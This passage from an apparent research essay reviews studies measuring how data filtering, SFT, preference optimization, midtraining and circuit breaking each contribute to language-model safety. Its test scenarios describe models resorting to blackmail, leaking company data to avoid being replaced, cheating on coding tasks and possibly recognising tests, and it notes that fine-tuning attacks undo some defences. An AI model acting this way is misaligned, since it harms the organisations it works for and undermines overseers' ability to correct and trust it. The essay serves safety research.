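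Other models show a similar pattern. SFT accounted for most of the improvement in OLMo 3. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, found that base models almost never refused, while their instruction-tuned versions refused reliably. But "instruction-tuned" can cover both SFT and preference optimization, so this comparison separates the stages less well than Google DeepMind's.

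The Gemini comparison is strong evidence that removing the later stages would have barely changed these scores. It is not enough to show that SFT was responsible, because there was no Gemini model with reinforcement learning but no SFT. If reinforcement learning alone would have made the model about as safe, SFT was sufficient but not necessary. One reader of the post also asked how the models scored after pretraining alone. Without that score, nobody can tell how much of the safety came from pretraining and how much came from SFT.

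The missing version of Gemini, trained with reinforcement learning but without SFT, could probably be built. In *RL Excursions during Pre-training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to pretraining checkpoints and found that it often matched SFT followed by reinforcement learning, though they measured reasoning accuracy. The OLMo 3 family also includes models trained without SFT. Latif and colleagues found that these models' unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3% after training on instruction following to 55.7% after training on general tasks, compared with 39.0% for the base model. The result for Gemini would therefore depend heavily on what the training rewarded.

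A later stage may also have little effect because its training data provide little signal for change. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the opinions that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models expressed on subjects such as immigration and abortion. SFT set these opinions early in training. Preference optimization usually altered them only slightly on standard data, in which the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values, but it did change them when the researchers built pairs with a clear contrast. One reader of the Gemini post suggested that Google might just be bad at safety reinforcement learning. Scores could also stay similar if some of the later training weakened safety and some of it restored the loss.

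### What SFT examples can carry

If an earlier model learned to refuse through reinforcement learning and then wrote the SFT examples for its successor, the successor would refuse after SFT alone. Researchers comparing the successor's checkpoints would attribute the refusals to SFT, although the behaviour first came from reinforcement learning in the earlier model.

*Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, found evidence for this kind of transfer a little later. The team took 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's SFT data, collected answers from different "teacher" models, and trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set of answers. They looked at two of Gemini's odd habits: doubting that the year is 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

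Both habits appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but they did not persist when the answers came from OLMo's original data, which two other models had written. The prompts were the same, so the difference came from the answers. A third trait, expressing negative emotion after repeated criticism, depended much less on which model wrote the answers, so not every trait is passed on in this way.

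The team points out that once a teacher has learned a behaviour, for example through reinforcement learning, passing it on by SFT is easier. A new Gemini may therefore acquire its safe behaviour during SFT, even if reinforcement learning on an earlier model helped create that behaviour. These experiments did not test refusals, so it is still unclear how much this matters for Gemini's safety scores.

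### A study with all four versions

A much smaller study includes the version that the Gemini comparison lacks. In *Think-Reflect-Revise*, Weng, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, to draft an answer, check it against a safety policy and revise it. SFT taught this routine from 5,000 examples, some about safety, and GRPO then rewarded safe and helpful answers. The researchers also trained the model with each stage alone. The table gives the average share of safe responses to three kinds of jailbreak that hide harmful requests in images.

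| Safe responses | No reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| No SFT | 43.9% | 81.6% |
| SFT | 90.2% | 98.9% |

SFT alone gained 46.3 points and reinforcement learning alone gained 37.7. These gains sum to 84.0 points, but the starting model was only 56.1 points short of a perfect score. In the usual order, with SFT first, a before-and-after comparison would attribute 46.3 points to SFT and 8.7 to reinforcement learning. If the order were reversed and the final score stayed the same, it would attribute 37.7 points to reinforcement learning and 17.3 to SFT.

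The top row of the table shows that reinforcement learning alone could have produced more than two-thirds of the total gain. A comparison like Google DeepMind's would have included only the bottom row, where the two scores are fairly close, so a reader might have concluded that SFT was responsible for most of the model's safety and that reinforcement learning mattered little. The table doesn't show that reinforcement learning could have done the same for Gemini, but the Gemini scores can't rule it out.

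Weng and colleagues call the two stages complementary and indispensable. The combination scored highest, but the interaction between them was −29.0 points. Nearly all of that was unavoidable, because even a perfect combined score would have given −27.9. Harder tests would be needed to show whether the stages really overlap this much.

The results also fit the argument about order. On a jailbreak that uses mirrored text, the starting model responded safely only 6.5% of the time. Reinforcement learning alone raised this to 59.5%, and SFT alone raised it to 90.5%. On the other two jailbreaks, the starting model already responded safely 50.1% and 75.0% of the time, and reinforcement learning alone averaged about 93%, slightly better than the 90% for SFT alone. Reinforcement learning seems to have worked best where the model already gave plenty of safe answers to reinforce, though three jailbreaks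 and one small model are not much evidence.

### Retraining from the same checkpoint

Comparing checkpoints can show that a stage changed a behaviour, but not which of its training examples were responsible. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, traced a change in OLMo 2 7B's behaviour to its training data. They found that the DPO stage had taught the model to comply with some harmful requests when the user added a harmless instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. The SFT checkpoint almost never complied with these requests. Without the added instruction, the DPO model still usually refused, so an ordinary safety test could easily have missed the problem.

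The DPO data consisted of 378,341 pairs of answers. To find the pairs responsible for the behaviour, the researchers recorded the SFT model's internal activity on each preferred answer and subtracted its activity on the rejected one. They calculated a similar difference between harmful and harmless answers to requests that triggered the behaviour, then ranked the pairs by how closely their differences matched it. In many of the top pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. These pairs came from an automatic process that collected answers from 20 models and used GPT-4o to grade them, and nobody had planted them.

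This ranking showed only which pairs resembled the behaviour. To test whether those pairs caused it, Xiao and Aranguri changed the data and repeated the whole DPO stage from the same SFT checkpoint. The baseline model was also retrained, but on unchanged data, according to Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a shorter account of the study. The researchers tested each model on 120 harmful requests with an added instruction, sampling 100 answers per request.

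| Change to the preference data | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | 7.63% |
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 2.86% |
| Remove 30,000 random pairs | 6.67% |
| Switch the labels on the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 1.66% |
| Switch the labels on 30,000 random pairs | 4.96% |

Filtering out the top-ranked pairs cut the behaviour by 63%, and switching their labels, so that the rejected answer became the preferred one, cut it by 78%. The effect of filtering depended more on choosing the right pairs. Removing random pairs cut the behaviour by only 13%, while switching random labels cut it by 35%, nearly half the reduction from switching the top-ranked pairs. Switching also lowered the model's score on a mathematics test from 72.5% to 68.2% and raised its refusals of harmless requests from 6.8% to 11.2%.

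The difference between OLMo 2's SFT and DPO checkpoints combines the effects of all the DPO data, which included pairs that rewarded refusal and pairs that affected the length and formatting of answers. Saved checkpoints can't separate these effects, but a developer can isolate the effect of the suspect data by retraining from the same starting model with the same procedure and changing only that data. A developer could also measure a safety layer this way, by repeating a stage without its safety examples.

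The result applies only to DPO after this particular SFT, and the study covers one behaviour in one family of models. Its confidence intervals reflect variation between prompts, not between training runs. Removing 12,000 random pairs raised the harmful rate to 8.18%, so differences of about one percentage point may be due to chance. Outsiders can rarely repeat such a study because it requires the training data as well as the checkpoints.

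Removing data can also fail to reveal a cause. In its study of teacher models, Google DeepMind identified the prompts, roughly 5% to 10% of the data, most closely connected with each of Gemini's two habits. Dropping those prompts barely changed the habits, but replacing Gemini's answers to them with the answers from OLMo's data removed the habits. A developer who tried only filtering would have wrongly concluded that those examples were harmless, because the rest of Gemini's answers were enough to teach the same behaviour.

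## Retraining with different pretraining data

A developer can measure the effect of SFT by comparing the model with a checkpoint saved just before that stage, but this doesn't work for a pretraining filter because every checkpoint has learned from filtered text. To measure the filter's effect, the developer has to train a second model from scratch with the removed documents left in. The Gemini comparison in the previous section included no such run, so it doesn't show how Gemini's pretraining data affected its safety.

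Removing knowledge from a finished model, known as unlearning, is a poor substitute for retraining. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that current unlearning methods fail after a few steps of further training on the removed subject, far fewer than the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood.

### Matching the runs and paying for them

Ideally, the two training runs differ only in whether the pretraining data is filtered. But filtering also leaves less data to train on, which could partly explain a filtered model's low score in biology. *Deep Ignorance*, by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, used a keyword filter that removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. To make up for the lost data, it trained the filtered model on some of the remaining documents twice. Every model therefore trained on 550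 billion tokens, and all had the same architecture.

Matching the number of tokens in this way makes the filtered text more repetitive, and it doesn't correct for the filter's mistakes. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) filtered out text about AI using keyword rules that flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. One flagged passage was a podcast excerpt that mostly advertised a course on networking. Retraining therefore measures the effect of a particular filter, including the loss of any harmless text it removes.

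The timing of the interventions has to match as well. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same data sources and interventions throughout, but started the interventions either at the beginning of pretraining or after 20% or 60% of the tokens. With ordinary text generation, the later starts often made the models most robust. With a generation method designed to favour safe text, starting at the beginning worked better. Two developers could therefore measure different effects from the same interventions because one began later.

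Both models then need SFT and preference optimization with the same examples and settings. This makes the comparison fair, although identical training can still change the two models by different amounts.

Each *Deep Ignorance* run took about 15,632 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 Nvidia H100s, and the computing contract for all the study's pretraining came to $476,000. Tice and colleagues estimate that one of their models took about 20,000 GPU-hours, including the later training, which costs about $35,000 at $1.75 an hour. In *Deep Ignorance*, building and running the most compute-intensive version of the filter took only 0.83% as much computation as training the model, so nearly all the cost of measuring a filter's effect comes from training the extra model without it.

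A training run takes roughly 6PD floating-point operations, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. A model with 10 times as many parameters, trained on 30 times as much text, would need 300 times the computation. At the price Tice and colleagues give, that is $10.5 million for one comparison model that the developer may never release, so the evidence below comes mostly from proxy models, which are smaller or simpler than the production models they stand in for.

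Testing changes to midtraining takes less compute. Several versions can start from the same pretrained checkpoint, so the developer has to repeat only the last part of training.

### Filtering and circuit breaking

*Deep Ignorance* includes all four model versions needed to see how a pretraining defence combines with one applied after pretraining: no defence, data filtering alone, circuit breaking alone, and both. Circuit breaking, the later defence, disrupts the model's processing of text on a forbidden subject.

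The researchers measured knowledge with a public multiple-choice test on biology related to biological weapons. Random guessing would score 25%, but a model could reach 46% by always choosing the longest answer. To reduce this problem, they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also used a harder format in which the model never sees the options side by side.

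On the 868 questions in their ordinary format, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the most heavily filtered one 35.4%. In a harder format, they scored 36.3% and 24.4%. The filter therefore appears to have removed about 40% of the score above chance in the ordinary format and all of it in the harder one. The filtered model averaged 55.5% on general tests, compared with 56.1% for the unfiltered one, so the filter did little damage elsewhere.

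The table describes how well each protected model could answer questions about biological threats.

| Test | Filtering | Circuit breaking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering from memory | Poorly | Poorly | Poorly |
| After further training | Still poorly | Much better | Still poorly |
| With the relevant text in the prompt | Well | Poorly | Poorly |
| After further training, with the relevant text in the prompt | Well | Well | Well |

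Circuit breaking soon stopped working when the researchers trained the model further, even on encyclopedia text unrelated to biology. The filtered models did not recover the missing knowledge from such text, because the text didn't contain it. But when the prompt included a scientific abstract with the answer, the filtered models could use it, while the models with circuit breaking mostly could not. The two defences therefore covered each other's weaknesses, but none of the defences held when the researchers combined further training with supplied text.

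The effect of removing each layer therefore depends on the test. In the model with both layers, removing the filter would matter a great deal after further training but very little when the prompt supplies the facts. The reverse is true of circuit breaking. On plain questions from memory, the two layers overlap, since either one alone removes most of the knowledge. A developer who tested only plain questions might decide that one layer was redundant and drop it.

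How effective a filter appears also depends on the strength of the attack. *DETER* (2026), a November study, tries to use the excluded text to make a model harder to retrain, but its main baseline is still filtering. It tunes the attacker's training settings, then measures how much further training on the subject a protected model needs to match the unfiltered one. An untuned attack could make the protection look better than it is.

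The 300 million tokens of further training in *Deep Ignorance* make a long test by the standards of earlier work, but that much training does not take much computation. Good data may be harder for an attacker to get than computation. The researchers cite a cost of more than $200,000 for creating the datasets and tests they relied on, which were deliberately less dangerous than real hazardous material.

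### Why ignorance is not refusal

The *Deep Ignorance* models had no instruction tuning, so they were not assistants that could decline a request, and none of the scores above is a refusal rate. In an assistant, this kind of filtering would mainly produce failed attempts rather than refusals. A model that lacks the relevant facts may still try to help, and it can succeed once someone supplies them, for example through a web search.

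Filtering seems to work better for some kinds of harm than for others. In earlier studies, models pretrained without toxic and generally harmful text were sometimes easier to attack after safety fine-tuning than unfiltered models. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that this is because filtering is better at withholding precise scientific knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, than at preventing propensities such as being rude or trying to comply with a harmful request. These propensities need no special knowledge, and a model may have to learn what bad behaviour looks like to avoid it. This hypothesis fits the results so far, but the study did not test it directly.

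A filter can also change how well refusal training works. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters after removing medical text, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from the training data. They compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens. At the largest size, the token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Both methods became more effective as the models grew, which is some reason to expect filtering to work in larger models too.

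The researchers then trained models to refuse medical questions. The token-filtered model learned this better than the unfiltered one, even though it knew far less medicine. In a real product, some of the refusals after SFT would depend on the filter, but a developer comparing checkpoints from before and after SFT would attribute all of them to SFT. The studies of toxic text suggest the opposite effect, so a developer can't assume that a filter will help refusal training on every subject.

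### Adding text about how AI systems behave

Tice and colleagues studied a propensity. Much of what people write about AI describes it behaving badly, and the researchers wanted to know whether a model picks up this behaviour from its pretraining text. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters:

- An unfiltered model, trained on ordinary web text. Its pretraining was the unfiltered run from *Deep Ignorance*.
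- A filtered model, trained without most of the text about AI.
- A model trained on the unfiltered text plus artificial documents about AI systems that choose a misaligned action, meaning one against their developers' intentions.
- A model trained on the unfiltered text plus artificial documents about AI systems that choose the aligned action.

The artificial documents made up about 1% of the training text. All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO, on a version of OLMo 3's training data that included safety examples.

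Each test question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own values. The table gives the share of misaligned choices on the 2,671 questions that were also the basis for the artificial documents.

| Misaligned choices | Before SFT and DPO | After, no system prompt | After, "AI assistant" prompt | After, "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt |
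|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 35% | 41% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 27% | 27% | 21% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 13% | 12% | 9% |

Before the later training, filtering lowered the rate by 14 points and adding aligned examples lowered it by 36. On 1,503 questions with no matching documents, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 40% of the time and the model with aligned examples 6%, so that model had not simply memorised answers. For this propensity, adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones, as one would expect from the distinction in *Deep Ignorance*.

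Filtering the data and including aligned examples helped only a little more than including the examples alone. Among models trained with the aligned examples, filtering lowered the rate from 9% to 4% before SFT and DPO. After SFT and DPO, filtering lowered the rate from 9% to 7% with the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, but the filtered version did slightly worse without a system prompt.

Most of the benefit of the aligned examples survived the later training. With the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model with aligned examples did so 9% of the time. SFT and DPO explain only part of the unfiltered model's fall from 45% to 34%, because the prompt also changed. The test before the later training told the model that it was an AI, so the "AI assistant" column is the closest match. By that comparison, SFT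 and DPO account for about 4 points of the fall, and the change in prompt accounts for the other 7.

The same SFT and DPO had very different effects on the four models. From the first column to the "AI assistant" column, the rate fell by 24 points in the model with misaligned examples and by 4 in the unfiltered model. It hardly changed in the filtered model and rose by 3 in the model with aligned examples, which had little room to improve.

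The model trained with added misaligned examples began worse than the unfiltered model, at 51% against 45%, but ended better, at 21% against 34% with the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt. The added documents would therefore look harmful to someone who tested only the pretrained models and helpful to someone who tested only the finished ones. Tice and colleagues suggest a model that has seen a lot of bad behaviour early on may represent it more clearly, which would make it easier for later training to suppress.

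The researchers also tried adding misaligned examples only near the end, either during midtraining or in a short extra stage afterwards. Those models started at 67% and 74% and ended at 42% and 43%, worse than the unfiltered model. This is consistent with early exposure helping, but those models were also trained on only about a tenth as many artificial tokens, so timing and amount changed together. The rate for the model exposed from the start also dropped sharply early in midtraining, while it was still being trained on misaligned examples, and the researchers had no clear explanation.

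Adding aligned examples late worked nearly as well. With the same prompt, the finished models chose the misaligned action 14% of the time when the examples came only in midtraining, and 9% of the time when they came in the extra stage.

The comparison with SFT and DPO is uneven because their safety examples mostly concerned misuse and toxic content, while the test concerned deception and power-seeking. Training on examples closer to the test might have had a larger effect. Under the same prompt, OLMo 2 7B chose the misaligned action 8% of the time and OLMo 3 7B 13%, without any of these artificial documents. Those models differ from the four in many ways, but their results show that a low rate does not require this kind of pretraining.

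The benefit lasted through further training on code and multiple-choice questions. But fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice made all four models misaligned on unrelated subjects too, and the aligned examples gave no protection.

### OpenAI's test on a larger model

The small models could not handle realistic tasks such as long conversations or using software tools. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested a model that could handle such tasks, about the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained one version on 340 million tokens of aligned examples from Tice and colleagues' dataset and another on the same amount of misaligned examples. A third version skipped this stage. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training, which might have hidden the effect of the examples.

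On the original study's two-option questions, the version trained with aligned examples did best and the one trained with misaligned examples did worst, as expected. Compared with the small models, all three versions chose well much more often, and the gaps between them were smaller. The gaps shrank further on the questions with no matching documents.

On seven chat tests, the two midtrained versions usually scored about the same. The version with aligned examples did better on a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, and the one with misaligned examples did better on a test of concern for human well-being. On tests where the model worked as an agent, such as coding tasks it could pass only by cheating, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

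Both midtrained versions did at least as well as the third version on every chat test. OpenAI suggests that any documents about alignment, whether the AI in them behaves well or badly, may make the subject more prominent to the model. But the third version had no midtraining, so extra training on any text might have produced part of the effect. A fourth version, midtrained on unrelated documents, would have tested this.

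On tests other than the original questions, additional reinforcement learning changed the scores more than the choice of documents did. Scores on every chat test except blackmail improved as the reinforcement learning continued, even though it trained the model on mathematics and code. If a developer had added aligned documents and lengthened the reinforcement learning in the same release, the longer reinforcement learning would probably have caused most of the improvement on these tests.

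OpenAI warns that the documents might also have made the models better at recognising tests. It did not measure this, so even the gap on the original questions might partly reflect evaluation awareness.

### Fine-tuning that contradicts midtraining

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, asked what happens when later training conflicts with the documents. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading ships. The dispatcher can choose the cheapest crew or follow the Charter, a set of fairness rules that never mentions cost. They trained one version of the model on documents about dispatchers who follow the Charter, another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit, and a control on the same amount of unrelated text.

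Each version then learned the task from 8,192 examples. In the basic condition, the Charter and the profit motive led to the same choice in every example, so the examples did not show which one the dispatcher was following. In the other condition, the researchers replaced 164 examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit over the Charter. They then tested the models on cases where the Charter and profit conflicted. The results below are for GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters, after midtraining on 190 million tokens of documents.

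| Choices that followed the Charter | Examples fit both motives | 2% favour profit |
|---|---|---|
| Midtrained on the Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Control | 37% | 5% |
| Effect of midtraining | 53 points | 8 points |

The Charter model fell from 90% to 13%, and the control model fell by 32 points. The effect of midtraining, measured as the difference between the two models, therefore shrank from 53 points to 8. The control model being close to zero may not fully explain this, because the effect also shrank when measured in odds. Midtraining multiplied the odds of following the Charter by about 15 in the basic condition and by about 3 in the other.

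Midtraining on a billion tokens of documents instead of 190 million did not solve the problem. The Charter model still followed the Charter only 17% of the time after the conflicting examples. In Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model, midtraining on the Charter had an effect of 32 points in the basic condition, but when 2% of the examples favoured profit, the model followed the Charter slightly less often than its control.

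In the opposite direction, the results are more mixed than the study's summary suggests. When 2% of the examples favoured the Charter, the GLM model midtrained on profit chose the profitable crew 46% of the time, down from 92%. Its control fell from 55% to 9%, so midtraining added 37 points in both conditions. For Gemma 3 27B, the effect of midtraining fell from 37 points to 6. The conflicting examples changed behaviour a great deal in every case, but they did not always erase the effect of midtraining. Only comparing each model with its control shows this.

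Questions about the Charter did not reveal the change in behaviour. One GLM model followed the Charter 90% of the time and another 13% of the time, but they answered questions on its rules with similar accuracy, and their answers favoured following rules over making money about equally often. A tester who relied on conversation would have concluded that midtraining was working in both.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether midtraining could teach rules that the later examples never showed. They left two of the Charter's seven clauses out of those examples, which now all favoured the Charter. After midtraining on the Charter, the GLM model followed the missing clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for the control. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. Much of the benefit seems to come from worked examples in the midtraining documents. When the later examples fitted both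 motives, midtraining raised Gemma 3 12B's overall rate of following the Charter from 22% to 65% if the documents included worked examples, but only to 37% if they described the rules in general terms.

The effect also depended on the kind of later training. When the researchers used reinforcement learning instead of SFT, on a model that answered without written reasoning, midtraining on the Charter made the model follow it only about 8 percentage points more often. Both the midtrained model and its control mostly chose profit. This test was less well matched, because the Charter model had read 190 million tokens while the control had read 50 million.

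### Why the studies reach different conclusions

All three studies found that the added documents could change the models' behaviour when the test was close to the documents and later training did not contradict them. Their designs differ in most other respects.

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI | Baines and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | About the size of o4-mini | 4 to 110 billion parameters |
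| Added documents | About 5.5 billion tokens throughout pretraining, or 500 million near the end | 340 million tokens after pretraining | 1 million to 1 billion tokens after pretraining |
| Later training | SFT and DPO, with safety examples | SFT and reinforcement learning, without safety examples | SFT, then examples of the task |
| Main tests | Two-option questions | The same questions, chat and agent tasks | Choices between two motives |
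| Control | No added documents | No midtraining | Unrelated documents |
| Training runs per version | One | One | Mostly one |

Different tests probably explain much of the disagreement between OpenAI and Tice and colleagues. They found effects in the same direction on the questions that both used. OpenAI's less favourable results came mainly from chat and agent tasks on which the small models were never tested. Those results limit what a developer can infer from the earlier study, but they do not contradict it.

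Model size alone is unlikely to explain the difference. In Baines and colleagues' experiments, midtraining had no visible effect on the smallest model but clearly affected the larger ones. The amount of text may matter more. OpenAI trained on far less artificial text than the main version in *Alignment Pretraining* did, and it acknowledges that 340 million tokens might have been too few. But it also used a different kind of later training, so nobody can tell from these studies how much of the difference came from the amount of text and how much from the later training.

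The content of the documents also differs between studies. Baines and colleagues cite more favourable results from model spec midtraining, which uses documents about the rules a model should follow, and from Anthropic's training on documents about its constitution. They also say that frontier developers may have better methods than the public ones their own study copied.

The number of training runs limits all these comparisons. Tice and colleagues' error bars show how much the scores varied across eight ways of presenting the questions, and Baines and colleagues tested each model on 3,000 choices. Neither figure shows how much the result would change if the researchers trained the same model again with a different random order of the data. If scores vary between such runs with a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two versions with n runs each has a standard error of

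σ√(2/n).

Suppose σ, the standard deviation between runs, is 3 percentage points. With one run of each version, the standard error of the difference between two versions is 4.2 points. The 24-point advantage of aligned examples after SFT and DPO would then be very unlikely to be due to chance, while the 6-point advantage of filtering could easily be. The surprising 13-point advantage of misaligned examples would be about three standard errors. But one run per version gives no estimate of σ, so the 3 points are only a guess. Tice and colleagues cite research suggesting that training is fairly stable from run to run, and say they could not afford to check.

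Running each of the four main versions three times would cost about $420,000. Repeating only the midtraining would be much cheaper, but all the copies would share one pretraining run, so the results would not show how much pretraining varies by chance from run to run.

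## Testing several layers in one crossed experiment

Retraining a model without one layer shows what that layer does in one stack. To find out whether it would do the same in a different stack, a developer has to test other combinations of layers. With two layers, each either included or left out, there are four combinations in all.

### Midtraining and fine-tuning on the same rules

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) studied two layers that both teach a model spec, a document describing how a developer wants its model to behave. The first layer is midtraining on artificial documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it. The second is fine-tuning on example conversations in which the assistant follows the spec.

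The researchers suspected that examples alone don't establish the reasons for a behaviour. To demonstrate this, they fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same chats about cheese, in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. They had already trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After the fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions.

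The safety test puts the model in charge of a company's email. The model discovers that it may soon be replaced, and it can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data. The fine-tuning conversations were short chats without tools, so they looked nothing like the test. The table gives the share of misaligned actions for Qwen2.5-32B.

| Misaligned actions | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
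|---|---|---|
| Without midtraining | 68% | 48% |
| With midtraining | 53% | 5% |

Li and colleagues used two kinds of fine-tuning examples, with and without written reasoning. The two figures on the right are comparable because both come from the same kind. Baines and colleagues retested the published models, both fine-tuned on examples with reasoning, and measured 47.9% and 3.3%, compared with 67.4% for the starting model.

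The 53% figure is less certain because it comes from a secondary summary, PaperAgent's *New Paradigm for LLM Alignment*. In their own article, Li and colleagues show the result for midtraining alone only in a chart, though they write that neither layer alone comes close to the two together.

The starting model was the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5, so the 68% already reflects whatever safety training its developer had given it.

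Midtraining lowers the misbehavior rate by 15 points alone (68% to 53%) and by 43 points when the model also has the fine-tuning (48% to 5%). Fine-tuning lowers it by 20 points alone and by 48 points with midtraining. If the two effects simply added up, the model with both layers would misbehave 33% of the time. The actual rate is 28 points lower, a strongly positive interaction, whereas the layers in most of the earlier examples overlapped.

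An interaction can appear in percentages but not on another scale, so statisticians often repeat the calculation with odds. The starting model's odds of misbehaving are 68 to 32, or 2.125. Midtraining alone multiplies them by 0.53 and fine-tuning alone by 0.43. Applying both factors gives odds of 0.49, again a rate of 33%. Doing the same with rates instead of odds, as for two layers that fail independently, gives 37%. The observed 5% is far below all three predictions, so the choice of scale does not explain the interaction.

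An error in the 53% figure probably would not explain the positive interaction either. In percentage points, the interaction stays positive as long as midtraining alone leaves more than 25% of actions misaligned. On the odds scale, the threshold is about 11%.

However, the size of the interaction may differ in other models. For Qwen3-32B, Li and colleagues report rates of 54% with neither layer, 14% with fine-tuning alone and 7% with both. Removing midtraining from that stack would raise the rate by 7 points instead of 43, and by only about 3 according to Baines and colleagues' measurements. The amount of fine-tuning also matters. When Li and colleagues increased it to as many as 80,000 examples, Qwen3 with fine-tuning alone did as well as Qwen3 with both layers, and both rates were close to zero. A developer who tested only that amount would have seen almost no benefit from midtraining.

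### Dividing the credit

Together, the two layers lowered Qwen2.5's misalignment by 63 points. One way to divide these points is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. It imagines switching the layers on one at a time, records how much each adds when its turn comes, and averages over every possible order. For layer i out of n layers, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

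S is a set of layers that are already on, |S| is their number, and v(S) is the improvement they produce together. The sum runs over every set that leaves out layer i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the layers in S come before i.

Two layers have only two orders, so each Shapley value is the average of the effect alone and the effect on top of the other layer:

- Midtraining: (15 + 43)/2 = 29 points
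- Fine-tuning: (20 + 48)/2 = 34 points

*Compositional RL* (2026) uses the Shapley value to divide credit among cooperating models and lists four conditions; only the Shapley value meets all four. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable contributors get equal shares, a contributor that never changes anything gets nothing, and the shares stay consistent when several problems are combined into one.

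Midtraining's 29 points are the 15 it produces alone plus half of the 28 that require both layers. Those 28 are split evenly under the condition about interchangeable contributors, because removing either layer loses all of them. No measurement could show that midtraining caused 14 of them. One could reasonably credit fine-tuning with more because it teaches the model to act on the spec, or midtraining with more because it supplies the reasons.

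Switching midtraining on or off in this experiment would also never change the rate by its Shapley value of 29 points. A developer considering dropping midtraining from the full stack should expect to lose 43 points, and one planning to use it without the fine-tuning should expect to gain 15. The Shapley value is more useful for dividing a fixed total, such as a budget or a bonus.

The shares also don't show how the layers interact. Two layers with independent effects of 29 and 34 points would get the same shares as these two, although dropping one would do much less damage. In the first section's invented example, where the layers overlapped, the classifier would get 45 requests and preference optimization 50, a similar split even though the interaction has the opposite sign. Anyone who reports Shapley values should therefore also report the four results used to calculate them.

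Even the ranking depends on the least certain figure, the 53% misaligned actions that midtraining alone left. With two layers, the gap between their shares equals the gap between their effects when each is used alone, which is 5 points here. If midtraining alone had left 45%, the ranking would reverse, with a share of 33 points for midtraining and 30 for fine-tuning.

### When the order of training changes

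The orders in the Shapley calculation are hypothetical. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the model with both layers always received midtraining first. Reversing the order of training might produce a different model, but switching layers on and off does not test this.

In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) tested 417 combinations of three kinds of change to finished models, mostly on Llama 3 8B, and applied the changes in both orders. The three kinds were unlearning, knowledge editing (correcting individual facts) and compression (deleting parameters or storing them less precisely, so that the model needs less computing power or memory to run).

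The paper proposes two measures. Order sensitivity is how much a score, such as how many edited facts the model still gets right, differs between the two orders of applying the interventions. Order-free error is the distance from a perfect score. The text describes it as using the better order, but the printed formula uses the worse one, so anyone who reuses the measure should state which they chose.

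Order often mattered a great deal. When the researchers edited facts by fine-tuning and then deleted parameters, the model lost the edits much faster than when they deleted the parameters first. Of the methods for storing parameters less precisely, GPTQ worked better after editing and AWQ worked better before it. Scores on a general knowledge test were poor predictors of these effects.

Compression also made unlearning less effective. Developers often compress a model just before release, so tests of the uncompressed model may overstate the protection that users get.

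Testing the order of layers makes an experiment larger. Two training layers require five versions of the model instead of four, because the model with both layers can be trained in two orders, and three layers require 16 instead of eight. Most of these versions make no sense for a frontier model, because its pretraining can't come last. Later studies have mainly examined when in pretraining a layer should begin. Tice and colleagues found that artificial documents changed the base model's misalignment more when they came later, while Sam and colleagues found that the best starting point depended on how the model generated its text.

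### Five layers from 14 training runs

A full crossed design for all five layers has 32 configurations. Training each one from scratch would take 96 runs, because every configuration needs pretraining, SFT and preference optimization. Fewer runs are needed in practice, because many configurations share their early stages, and the system prompt and classifier are added to finished models.

| Stage | Training runs | What they cover |
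|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2 | Filtered and unfiltered text |
| SFT | 4 | Each pretrained model, with and without safety examples |
| Preference optimization | 8 | Each SFT model, with and without a preference for safer responses |
| System prompt and classifier | 0 | Four settings for each of the eight finished models |

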